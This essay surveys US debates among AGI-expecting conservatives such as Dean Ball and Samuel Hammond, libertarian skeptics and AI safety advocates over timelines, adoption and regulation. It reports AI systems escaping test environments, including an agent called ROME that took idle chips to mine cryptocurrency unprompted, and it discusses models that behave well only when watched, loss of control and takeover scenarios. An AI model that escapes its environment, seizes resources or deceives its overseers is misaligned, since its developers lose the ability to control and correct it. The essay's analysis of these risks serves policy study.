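# Where conservatives who expect AGI disagree with libertarian skeptics and AI safety advocates

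## The three positions and who holds them

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Americans who work on technology policy have argued over whether government should regulate the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and how soon. The argument does not follow party lines. A small number of writers and former officials on the political right expect AI to match human intelligence within years and to remake society, yet they oppose most proposals to regulate it. AI safety advocates make much the same forecast but want binding rules before a catastrophe happens. Libertarian skeptics also oppose the rules, largely because they doubt the forecast or the danger. "AGI-aware conservatives" is a description of the first group, which has no agreed name for itself.

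### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Definitions vary, which makes forecasts hard to compare. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This definition is stricter because it requires AI to outperform people rather than match them, but looser because it excludes work that nobody pays for.

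Superintelligence is AI that clearly exceeds the best humans in all or nearly all cognitive domains, but people who predict it can mean different things. Dean Ball, the most prominent of the AGI-aware conservatives, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in a 2025 interview that narrow superintelligence already exists in systems such as the protein-structure model AlphaFold. He also expects general superintelligence, probably within five to ten years of the interview. But he rejects the idea of an almost godlike machine that can design anything by thought alone and build it overnight.

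A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models. Each release changes which models qualify. Lawmakers need a firmer boundary, so they usually define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The best-known threshold, which Ball dislikes, is 10^26 operations.

A crux is a claim that would change a person's policy conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Ball gives an example in *2023*, an essay from 2026 about the views he formed three years earlier. Some safety advocates think a superintelligent system could work out molecular nanoengineering, or how to build machines at the scale of molecules, more or less instantly. Ball thinks it could not, and writes that he would support a ban on AI development if he agreed with them. Whether technology has been good for humanity is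 probably not a crux, because a safety advocate can share all of Ball's enthusiasm for past inventions and still want strict rules for AI.

### What each group believes

AGI-aware conservatives hold that:

- AGI is likely soon and will change the economy and government profoundly.
- A few AI risks are grave enough to concern the state, above all catastrophic misuse.
- Regulators understand the technology poorly, and rules they write early tend to outlast their reasons.
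- Law should therefore stay light and narrow for now.

Libertarian skeptics hold that:

- AGI is not near, or would not be catastrophic, or would not justify new rules for AI in any case.
- Existing law can deal with most of the harm AI does.
- Regulators slow innovation and often end up serving the firms they oversee.

AI safety advocates hold that:

- AGI may come soon, with superintelligence not far behind.
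- Such systems could cause a catastrophe, including one in which people can no longer stop them.
- Companies in a race will not restrain themselves enough.
- Binding rules need to be in place before the danger arrives.

The conservatives thus share the safety advocates' forecast and the libertarians' distrust of regulators. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, an essay from the spring of 2026, Ball describes himself as a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, but complains that libertarians have mostly denied that catastrophic AI risks exist. He thinks this denial is bad strategy even for people who fear the state. He argues that national-security agencies will discover for themselves what frontier models can do, and that skeptics of state power who have refused to discuss the subject will have no say in what happens next.

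### Ball and Hammond

The two main AGI-aware conservatives both have ties to the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank with a broadly positive view of AI. Ball is a former research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, and writes the newsletter *Hyperdimensional*. In 2025 he spent about five months in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he drafted much of the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's national AI strategy. Trump announced the plan on July 23, 2025. Ball describes himself in *Biography* as its "primary staff drafter", while his FAI colleagues Graves and Bodach (2026) credit him with co-authorship in *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures*.

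In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ball called himself "a regulation sceptic and techno-optimist". He opposes laws against algorithmic discrimination, rules on algorithmic pricing and design, most regulation of how businesses use AI, and any pause or ban on development. He accepts a role for the state only in dealing with what he calls catastrophic risks, which are extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an advanced AI system, such as a cyberattack on hospitals or power plants. Even then, he wants private institutions to stand between the government and the labs.

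Ball admits that his libertarian and conservative instincts remain in conflict. He thinks AI might one day perform many of the state's core functions, which intrigues him as a libertarian and frightens him as a conservative. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* treats it as obvious that conservatism conflicts with any project to build superintelligence, and as more remarkable that Ball presents the automation of government as a classical-liberal hope.

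Samuel Hammond is FAI's director of AI policy and chief economist. He joined FAI from the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, and had earlier worked as an economist for the Canadian government (Foundation for American Innovation, *Samuel Hammond*, 2026). He was once, in his own words, a "hardcore libertarian". In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview from the Center for Humane Technology, he said that reading history had persuaded him that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom are recent constructions, and that in some cases they arose because states grew stronger. He also said that AGI was quite near and that institutions would have to change as much as they did during the Industrial Revolution, but in far less time.

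Ball and Hammond both want extensive deregulation. Ball wants to deregulate the physical world so that robots and self-driving cars can spread, and Hammond would cancel most existing regulation in sectors such as health care, finance and education. But they disagree about AI labs. Hammond said that, if he could do both at once, he would combine deregulation with more rigorous oversight of the labs and specific safety standards for developing powerful AGI. He has also called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI safety, though he opposes a secret government lab that builds AGI itself. Ball regards the state as a tragic necessity and looks for ways to limit it, while Hammond thinks a capable state helped make liberty possible and is more willing to expand its role.

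In 2025 Hammond thought that larger models had become, in some senses, easier to control. Then OpenAI and other labs reported AI systems breaking out of their test environments. By August 2026, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), he was comparing the situation to Goethe's poem about an apprentice who cannot stop the broom he has enchanted. Ball's views have moved in the same direction while he has been working at the company where the best-known escape took place.

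### Ball's position at OpenAI

Ball joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026 as head of a new team called Strategic Futures, and remains a non-resident senior fellow at FAI. He announced the move and its terms in a newsletter post, *That Untravell'd World*. The team reports to OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, and covers catastrophic risk, AI that improves itself, the labour market, and relations between labs and governments. Its work includes legislative proposals and the company's internal governance.

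So he now helps propose laws for a company they would bind. OpenAI has a large stake in them. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* that the company hired him in the run-up to a planned share offering. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that wants federal law to displace state AI laws. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has accused the company of working to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks people who move between government and industry, profiles Ball in its series *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026).

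Ball answers that nobody at OpenAI approves or edits his newsletter, social media posts or forthcoming book, though he acknowledges that he may have to keep quiet about lawsuits, unreleased products and confidential plans. He also expects few sharp disagreements, since he took the job partly because he believes he and OpenAI's leaders want similar things. Kwon told Axios in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that the two sides would not always agree and that this was good.

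His main views predate his job at OpenAI, so the job cannot explain where they came from. He argued against most AI regulation in the 2025 interview, months before he began to think about working inside a lab. It is harder to know how much to discount his statements since July 2026, particularly where they coincide with company policy. That month he signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development if the need arises. OpenAI endorsed the letter, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

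There is, however, some evidence that Ball speaks independently of OpenAI, his employer. In September he told Axios that the company had no formal policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents and that he wanted one. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that in an October lecture he urged his audience to reject what he called the industry's "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace people as the force that directs society. Neither remark did OpenAI much harm, so a better test would be whether he supports a bill that the company is fighting.

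### The libertarian skeptics and the safety advocates

Adam Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. The title of his book *Permissionless Innovation* has become shorthand for the view that new technologies should be legal by default. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, runs AI policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, he attacks the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as an extreme proposal to outlaw promising work. Two older Washington institutions hold similar views: the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against many kinds of regulation, and the libertarian Cato Institute.

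Safety advocates differ about how much to ask for. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind an October 2025 open letter that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is reliably safe and controllable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI that does AI research leads quickly to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, takes a more conditional view than Tegmark's letter. He explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that until July 2026 he thought a forced slowdown would be premature, though he did want mandatory safety tests for labs and a halt to frontier training at any lab that failed. He endorsed the pacing letter, as Ball did, but would have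 named the risk to human survival more openly.

### Other camps on the right

Most conservatives who speak about AI belong to none of these groups. In August 2026 The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorted them into three camps. The first is religious and populist critics of AI, such as Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and the former White House strategist Steve Bannon. The second is techno-optimists, often called accelerationists, who want AI built and deployed as fast as possible. They include the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, who was the White House "AI czar" until 2026. The third camp falls between these two and includes most elected Republicans, who are friendly to business and not very committed either way.

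The populists want far more restraint than Ball or Hammond does, and their reasons don't depend on expecting AGI. They worry about jobs, children, local communities and the power of a few rich companies. Joe Allen, a writer from this camp, told Mitchell that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs, but he still wanted the states to obstruct the companies that build it (*Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, 2026). Some populists have sided with the safety advocates. Bannon, for example, signed the 2025 letter against superintelligence (Nolan, *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI labs*, 2025), while Ball opposes bans of that kind.

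The American Conservative places Ball among the accelerationists and calls him probably their most eloquent spokesman. The label fits his temperament, and he shares their wish to deregulate. But this grouping is based on how warmly people welcome AI, so it obscures their differences over what AI might do. The magazine says accelerationists want regulation to be as permissive as possible, whereas Ball wants law to address catastrophic risk. In *2023*, he explicitly breaks with an "anti-doom" crowd that he says dismisses nearly every AI risk that seems exotic. The magazine would presumably put Chilson in the same camp as Ball, although Chilson mocks the fear of superintelligence and Ball is now planning for it.

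Hammond fits the scheme even less well. Unlike Sacks and Andreessen, he wants stricter oversight of the labs. He also wants to keep the most advanced American chips out of China, while Sacks supports selling chips there. The magazine concedes that views on export policy don't line up with its three camps, and that FAI owes part of its influence to being able to talk to all of them.

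## How soon AGI will come and how much it will change

In this debate, "short timelines" can mean any of three things: that some lab will soon have a system able to do most of what people do with their minds, that such a system will improve quickly once it exists, or that companies, armies and governments will soon put it to use. A person can believe any one of these without the others. According to Lockwood, who collects such predictions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2026 that AI able to do most or all jobs would probably arrive in much less than five years, but might then take one to five years to spread into white-collar work.

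AGI-aware conservatives mostly agree with safety advocates about how capable AI will become. Ball disagrees with the safety advocates about pace and adoption, while Hammond expects adoption to be easier than Ball does. Libertarian skeptics either doubt that AI will become so capable or think its capability matters less than the other two groups suppose.

### When the capability will exist

In December 2025 Ball told 80,000 Hours that the chance of superintelligence within 20 years was more than 80%, and maybe 90%. He added that it might take a little longer than his estimate of five to ten years. He thought AI was arguably already better than the average person in many domains, and that it would overtake the best people field by field over one to ten years rather than all at once.

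Hammond had reached similar dates two years earlier. In a 2023 interview with the Future of Life Institute, which appears in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he predicted that this decade would bring systems able in principle to learn anything a person can from a few examples. He relied partly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which had estimated roughly when labs could match human performance by brute force. Epoch based its estimate on how much information the brain processes, how much computing power labs will have, and how model performance improves with scale. Its most likely year was 2029 and its median was 2036. Hammond treated these dates as an upper bound because he expected researchers to find better methods too, though he didn't claim to know which ones. An economist, he compared AI to oil, where high prices lead people to find new supplies even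 if nobody can say beforehand that fracking will provide them.

In *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), Hammond described AGI to a House subcommittee as a system that performs at human level or better at any task. At the time, median forecasts on Metaculus, a prediction site, ranged from 2026 to 2031, depending on the definition. In the earlier interview, he had used a less demanding standard, saying that once experts could not tell a machine's scientific manuscript from a human's, it would be academic to debate whether the machine was real AGI.

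By late 2026 many forecasts were shorter still. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported the view of Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, and in November the news site Digg reported that of his co-founder Shane Legg. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gathered the views of Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He also interviewed Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen.

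| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | AGI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
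| Erdil | The same intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, if nobody slows down | One in three within a year |

These forecasts are hard to rank because they concern different things. Legg sets a fairly low bar, the abilities of typical people. Hassabis says "human-level" too, but he has proposed an "Einstein Test" that almost no human could pass: deriving general relativity after being trained only on what people knew in 1911. Erdil gives a one-in-five chance of a sudden leap within about two years, but his median forecast for full automation is 2040, so quoting only one of these figures would make him sound like either an alarmist or a skeptic.

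Ball's estimate of five to ten years, counted from his interview, means about 2030 to 2035. That is later than Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, but the difference may not matter very much. Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different, and that society needs a workable plan in either case.

Recent experience favours people with shorter timelines. In October Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, as did the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and so did Todd. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and only by a little. What they predicted would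 take six months tended to take between six and 18, so it is a mistake to dismiss their forecasts as salesmanship. But 18 months is a short record, and someone who is right about the next model may still be wrong about superintelligence. Lockwood also records a prediction that will soon provide a harder test. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.

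### How fast it will improve

Kokotajlo's dates depend on AI speeding up AI research. Ball accepts that this has begun, but he expects a shortage of computing power to hold the labs back for at least five years, and he thinks all research runs into diminishing returns. He therefore predicts fast progress without an intelligence explosion. Libertarian skeptics have less to say about how fast things would change after AGI, since they doubt it is coming.

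One common measure of the pace of AI progress is the length of task that AI can handle. The research group METR times skilled people on software tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of that length at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Task length grows a little over threefold in a year at the historical rate and more than sixfold at the 2025 rate.

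Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that progress would be much faster in 2025, perhaps fast enough for models to manage eight-hour tasks by August, but this did not happen. Models improved somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps. Progress has since sped up again, at least at Anthropic, where METR estimated in November 2026 that models were improving about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025. This is evidence against a plateau, but it does less to show whether Ball or Kokotajlo is right, because an explosion and a strong but bounded acceleration would look much the same at the start.

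### How fast society will adopt it

Ball's most distinctive argument is about adoption. He thinks intelligence alone cannot solve some kinds of problem, because a system also needs access to the physical world, which it will get only as fast as people replace their equipment. He said the worry in the White House was how to get current AI into military operations at all. Different vendors make the military's hardware, and much of it cannot exchange data. The defence company Anduril is building a common software layer, but Ball thought that even if it succeeded, connecting everything would take 15 or 20 years, perhaps more. Some American nuclear submarines are not due to retire until the 2050s.

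Laws also slow adoption. Ball mentions workplace safety rules that require a person to do inspections a drone could do, and laws in Nevada and Illinois that bar chatbots from providing mental health services. He expects other occupations to seek similar protection.

Ball finds a sudden AI takeover implausible partly because he expects adoption to be slow, but he also wants to remove many of the rules that slow it down. Without those rules, adoption would face fewer obstacles, though replacing machinery such as submarines would take time under any law. His argument is therefore weakest for work done entirely on computers, where there is little equipment to replace.

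Hammond thinks that adoption could be easy once AI is reliable enough. Older automation forced businesses to redesign their work around the machine, as factories did when they broke the shoemaker's craft into repetitive steps. A general system might watch someone work for an hour or two and then take over, with nothing else changed. He told the Future of Life Institute that the world would probably have AGI before it got rid of the last fax machine. Ball would see the fax machine as a sign of how slowly institutions change, but Hammond means that they may not need to change much before AI can do their work.

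Hammond makes an exception for government, which he warned in his testimony could become the main bottleneck to the benefits of AI. The Food and Drug Administration approves about 50 new drug molecules a year, and he doubted that it could cope with 500 or 5,000. Even if nobody misused the technology, AI lawyers could overwhelm the courts, and automated requests for public records could overwhelm government agencies. Hammond expects private users to adopt AI quickly and the state to fall behind, while Ball expects friction nearly everywhere.

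Neither thinks that the change would be small if it came slowly. Ball told 80,000 Hours that economic output would be much higher by 2040, but that human wellbeing might not rise with it. In one dark future he described, AI does nearly all the cognitive work. Rents go to a few owners and protected professionals, such as lawyers, whom the courts still require to be human. Most other people do things for one another, such as home care, religious practice or sex work, in something like a gift economy. He compared this with the invention of agriculture, which by his reading of a disputed literature left people worse nourished than hunter-gatherers for a very long time.

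Safety advocates can accept much of what Ball says about submarines and inspections without being reassured by it. Christiano argues in his interview with Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data center could still have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If so, the time hospitals take to install new software would hardly matter. Slow adoption gives society time to deal with lost jobs and outdated institutions, but whether it also protects against a hostile system depends on how much such a system could do before most of the economy had adopted it.

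### AI as a normal technology

The fullest case for slow adoption comes from two computer scientists who are not libertarians. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor proposed treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which they find in both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

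They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users learn how to use them, and then organisations and laws adapt. Different things limit the speed of each stage, and better models remove only some of these limits. American air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

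In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if its capabilities advance rapidly. Their theory is easy to misread as a prediction that AI will stall. They were puzzled when readers disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 came to agree with them, because a weak model is not evidence for their theory. They wrote that a breakthrough should not count against it either.

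The relevant evidence is how people use AI. Nearly a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. An American Medical Association survey found that 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. ChatGPT took about two months to reach 100 million users, but apparently needed another year to reach 200 million.

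These figures are good evidence that people can have access to AI without relying on it. But they are old, and they describe chatbots rather than agents that can carry out a whole project. Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their position since. Their site lists a June 2026 essay on why AI has not replaced software engineers "and won't", and an August essay that reports, from two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended research on AI. They also helped write a paper on agent reliability, which according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026) proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind. Reliability matters for adoption because an employer who cannot tell which answers are wrong still has to pay someone to check them all.

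The theory is rather hard to test because no breakthrough would count against it, but its proponents have made some predictions that could fail. They think AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. When safety advocates asked them about 2027, they said it would look pretty much like 2025. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

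The newsletter writer oliviahelens accepts their facts but rejects the label "normal". In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, she objects that AI could have gradual effects at first and still be unlike any earlier technology. She still thinks their policy conclusions may be right. She argues that because AI is not normal, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. AGI-aware conservatives reason in much the same way, since they too expect something extraordinary and conclude that America should keep building.

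### Two libertarian arguments

Libertarians make two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first is that AGI is not near, or would be nothing special. Chilson comes closest to this when he ridicules the idea that a superintelligence is coming to kill everyone, though a person could reject that idea and still expect AI to surpass human beings. The second is that AI may change a great deal but does not need new law. Thierer's "permissionless innovation" can take this form, because new technologies can be presumed legal even if they change a great deal, as the internet did.

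Narayanan and Kapoor's work is more useful for the argument about law. They hold that AI's benefits and risks appear when people deploy it, rather than when labs develop it. Many laws already cover deployment. A doctor who let a chatbot make careless decisions about patients would face malpractice suits and professional discipline even if Congress had never passed an AI act.

But libertarians can use only part of this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor include government regulation of medical devices among the things that restrain doctors, and they want governments to invest in society's ability to withstand shocks. Their argument also works best for harms that begin when a customer uses AI. AI systems have already broken out of test environments at OpenAI and other labs, and rules for users of finished products do not cover accidents that happen before a product exists.

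### The results of 2026

In his 2025 interview, Ball predicted that AI could settle what was then one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, the Riemann hypothesis (an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers). He said labs would not need a new architecture to do it, just extensive search and scaled-up versions of their existing reasoning models.

An unreleased version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. Anthropic reported that it did make progress on a related problem. The hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, and Claude raised the proven minimum share of those points that behave as Riemann thought from 41.6% to 67.2%. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof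 of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer, and two Lean organisations endorsed it the next day. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

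Ball was right that AI would soon be able to prove the Riemann hypothesis. It is less clear whether he was right about the method, because a human mathematician steered the search and Anthropic's models had changed in the meantime. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician and writer Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. The proof is strong evidence of AI's capability. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can check every step and nobody has to replace a machine or change a law before using the result.

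The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients have paid for, and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. This is hard to explain if AI is good only at exams. The rise is also some evidence of how fast AI is improving, although progress was uneven, since the next-best models in Anthropic's table, one of them from OpenAI, scored only about 21%.

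Neither result is strong evidence about adoption. A freelance project has a brief and a final delivery, whereas an employee has to learn the job, remember last month's decisions and deal with colleagues. A client who can use only two projects in five also has to identify the usable ones. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but calls it totally wrong to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn.

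The year's results therefore weakened the case of libertarians who rely on AGI being far away. They did much less to weaken the case of those who say existing law is enough, who can accept every result in mathematics and still ask what new kind of injury it has caused. Ball's forecast of capability held up well and may even have been too cautious, but a proof and a set of freelance projects cannot test his claim that the physical world will take decades to catch up.

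## Whether AI could escape control and whether to slow it down

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a November 2025 episode of Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates, Tegmark and Ball debated whether to ban superintelligence. Shapira asked both how likely a catastrophe was if governments did little more than they were already doing. Ball put the chance that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Tegmark put the chance that people would lose control at over 90% if companies could still legally launch superintelligence and worry about lawsuits later.

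### What the two numbers measure

Tegmark's 90% is 9,000 times Ball's 0.01%, but Ball was estimating the chance of a violent takeover. Tegmark was estimating the chance of loss of control, which also includes worlds where machines look after people well but people no longer have a say in what happens.

Ball's figure also leaves out the future that worries him most. He fears AI could create a society of rent collectors, ruled by a few people of doubtful legitimacy who control the means of violence. He called this outcome very likely and thought that licensing AI would make it even more likely.

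Ball and Tegmark also made different assumptions about the labs. Ball suspected that any leading lab with a model that seemed able to overthrow the US government would call the government instead of releasing the model. Tegmark answered that the makers of thalidomide wouldn't have released it either if they had known it caused severe birth defects. His 90% estimate is conditional on somebody launching superintelligence under present law. He is fairly optimistic overall because he expects governments to prevent that.

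Neither number is well supported. Tegmark cited a paper he wrote with three graduate students about one popular plan for control, in which people use weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones, step by step. In their most optimistic scenario, the plan failed 92% of the time. But this is the failure rate of one method in one model, and labs may find other methods. Ball gave no calculation. He first said "sub 1%" and then settled on 0.01%, so his figure is probably best read as "very unlikely".

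### How powerful superintelligence would be

The case for slowing down has four premises: superintelligence is feasible, nobody knows how to control it, AI could improve itself quickly, and a mistake could not be undone.

Ball accepts the first premise, which some skeptics reject. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport flatly denies that Anthropic or OpenAI can create such a system. That position has been harder to defend since AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Ball objects instead to the inference from intelligence to power. He told Tegmark that by about 2030 a system might have solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and surpassed everyone at coding and legal reasoning without posing the danger Tegmark feared.

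Ball gives his reasons in *2023*. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, and thinks most interesting facts cannot be worked out from first principles. Suppose a dry planet is about to gain an atmosphere. Even a superintelligence with a perfect map could not predict exactly where the rivers will run in 50 years, because no calculation would be faster than waiting for the rain to carve them. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this "computational irreducibility". Other knowledge is secret, or spread among people who could not write it down. For example, no single employee of the chipmaker TSMC knows everything the company knows.

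A hostile AI would need capital, have to act in systems it could not predict, lack hidden knowledge, and keep running into human oversight. Ball thinks these obstacles together would defeat it, even if its developers had built in no safeguards.

His critics say he overestimates how powerful AI would have to be to defeat people. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI would only have to be better than people, not all-powerful. It compares AI to a tiger cub, whose owner should judge it by what it will be able to do as an adult. By the time AI has matured, it may be running armies, laboratories and most of the economy.

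In *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, another reply from 2026, a newsletter writer named Alon addresses each of the four obstacles. On capital, Alon describes ROME, an AI agent that researchers affiliated with Alibaba were training. It escaped its test environment, found idle chips and used them to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. On hidden knowledge, Alon notes that nine TSMC engineers were caught in 2025 photographing confidential plans for the company's most advanced chips. People also give secrets away to chatbots, and in a 2026 survey 48% of employees admitted entering sensitive company or customer information into them. On complex systems, Alon argues that people reshape economies without being able to predict them, and on human oversight, that much weaker AI already fools people regularly.

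These examples show that an AI could get past each obstacle, at least sometimes. They are less convincing against Ball's claim about the obstacles in combination, because stealing some computing time is much easier than running a chip factory. A better test, suggested by a commenter on Ball's essay, is whether AI will be able to do every task the economy needs, including building the machines that make chips. Humans do all this without being able to predict the course of every river. If AI could do it too, it could survive without people, and Ball's examples of impossible predictions would be irrelevant. Ball also doubts that AI will automate most human labour, which probably supports his low estimate better than those examples do.

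Chilson makes a libertarian version of the argument in a January 2026 Reason review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it. Chilson objects that this definition assumes what they need to prove. Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but cannot clear it, and an economist can understand a market without directing it. Chilson adds that markets both predict and steer, yet nobody fully understands or controls them, and they have made people rich. Chilson argues that a superintelligence would have to deal with markets, societies and ecosystems that react to what it does, and that it could not predict them any more than a human planner can.

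Chilson is right that prediction and action are different abilities. But his further claim that language models only predict, and that engineers build the goal-setting parts of AI agents by traditional methods, is outdated. Labs now train models directly to carry out long tasks, and ROME escaped during this kind of training. The comparison with markets is also flawed, because markets are made of people and would not continue without them.

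### Whether anyone could control it

Alignment means getting an AI system to hold reliably to a given set of values. Tegmark says most scientists in the field agree that they have no idea how to align, or otherwise control, something vastly smarter than themselves. Ball agrees that nobody has solved the problem and doubts that anyone ever will, but he expects developers to get by with gradual improvements. He thinks language models are easier to align than humans. He also sees alignment as a core part of the product rather than an added safety feature, and thinks companies will keep working on it because customers will not trust important work to an AI with poor judgement.

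Alon replies that customers pay for control rather than alignment because they can see control but not alignment. A company can show that its model refuses to help make a bioweapon, but nobody can yet show whether a model shares human values or only behaves well when watched. Ball concedes part of this. He imagines that much of America depends on a model called Claude 10, and that Anthropic trains Claude 11 on data that make this dependence obvious. He admits that he does not know how much harder alignment would then become.

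Ball also thinks that a misaligned AI would have little reason to fight. He told 80,000 Hours that the most successful conquerors of the modern era are businesses rather than countries. He argued that war is expensive and leaves both sides worse off on balance, while intelligent people usually look for deals that benefit everyone. An AI seeking power would therefore try to create enormous economic value. Ball acknowledged that this world would be very hard to distinguish from one in which the AI was properly aligned.

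But trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Tegmark imagines robots that do research, mine metals and build more robots, and so don't need human partners. Ball's comparison is not entirely comforting either, since a business that outcompetes everyone ends up with the power even without using force. He described AI becoming a force in history much as "the market" is today, and said he was not sure whether to call that loss of control, though Tegmark presumably would.

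The 2026 escapes from test environments also weaken Ball's argument that labs would not release a dangerous model, because a model can do damage before anyone decides whether to release it.

### How fast AI could improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. Ball told Tegmark that every general-purpose technology improves itself in a similar way. People use iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, and this has often led to rapid progress but never to a runaway process. Tegmark accepted this history but argued that people had always been part of the process and had kept it slow. A nuclear bomb explodes quickly because one atom sets off two, two set off four, and nobody has to approve the next step. If AI researchers thought a hundred times faster than people and could copy their knowledge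 instantly, he said, they might make more progress in a month than people would in a thousand years.

The comparison with a bomb leaves out the need for experiments. AI systems that do research can copy themselves but not the chips they need to test their ideas. This is why Ball expects limited computing power and diminishing returns to prevent an explosion. He clearly takes the subject seriously, though, and in February 2026 he published a two-part essay, *On Recursive Self-Improvement*, the second part of which is about what policymakers should do.

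### METR's assessment of Anthropic

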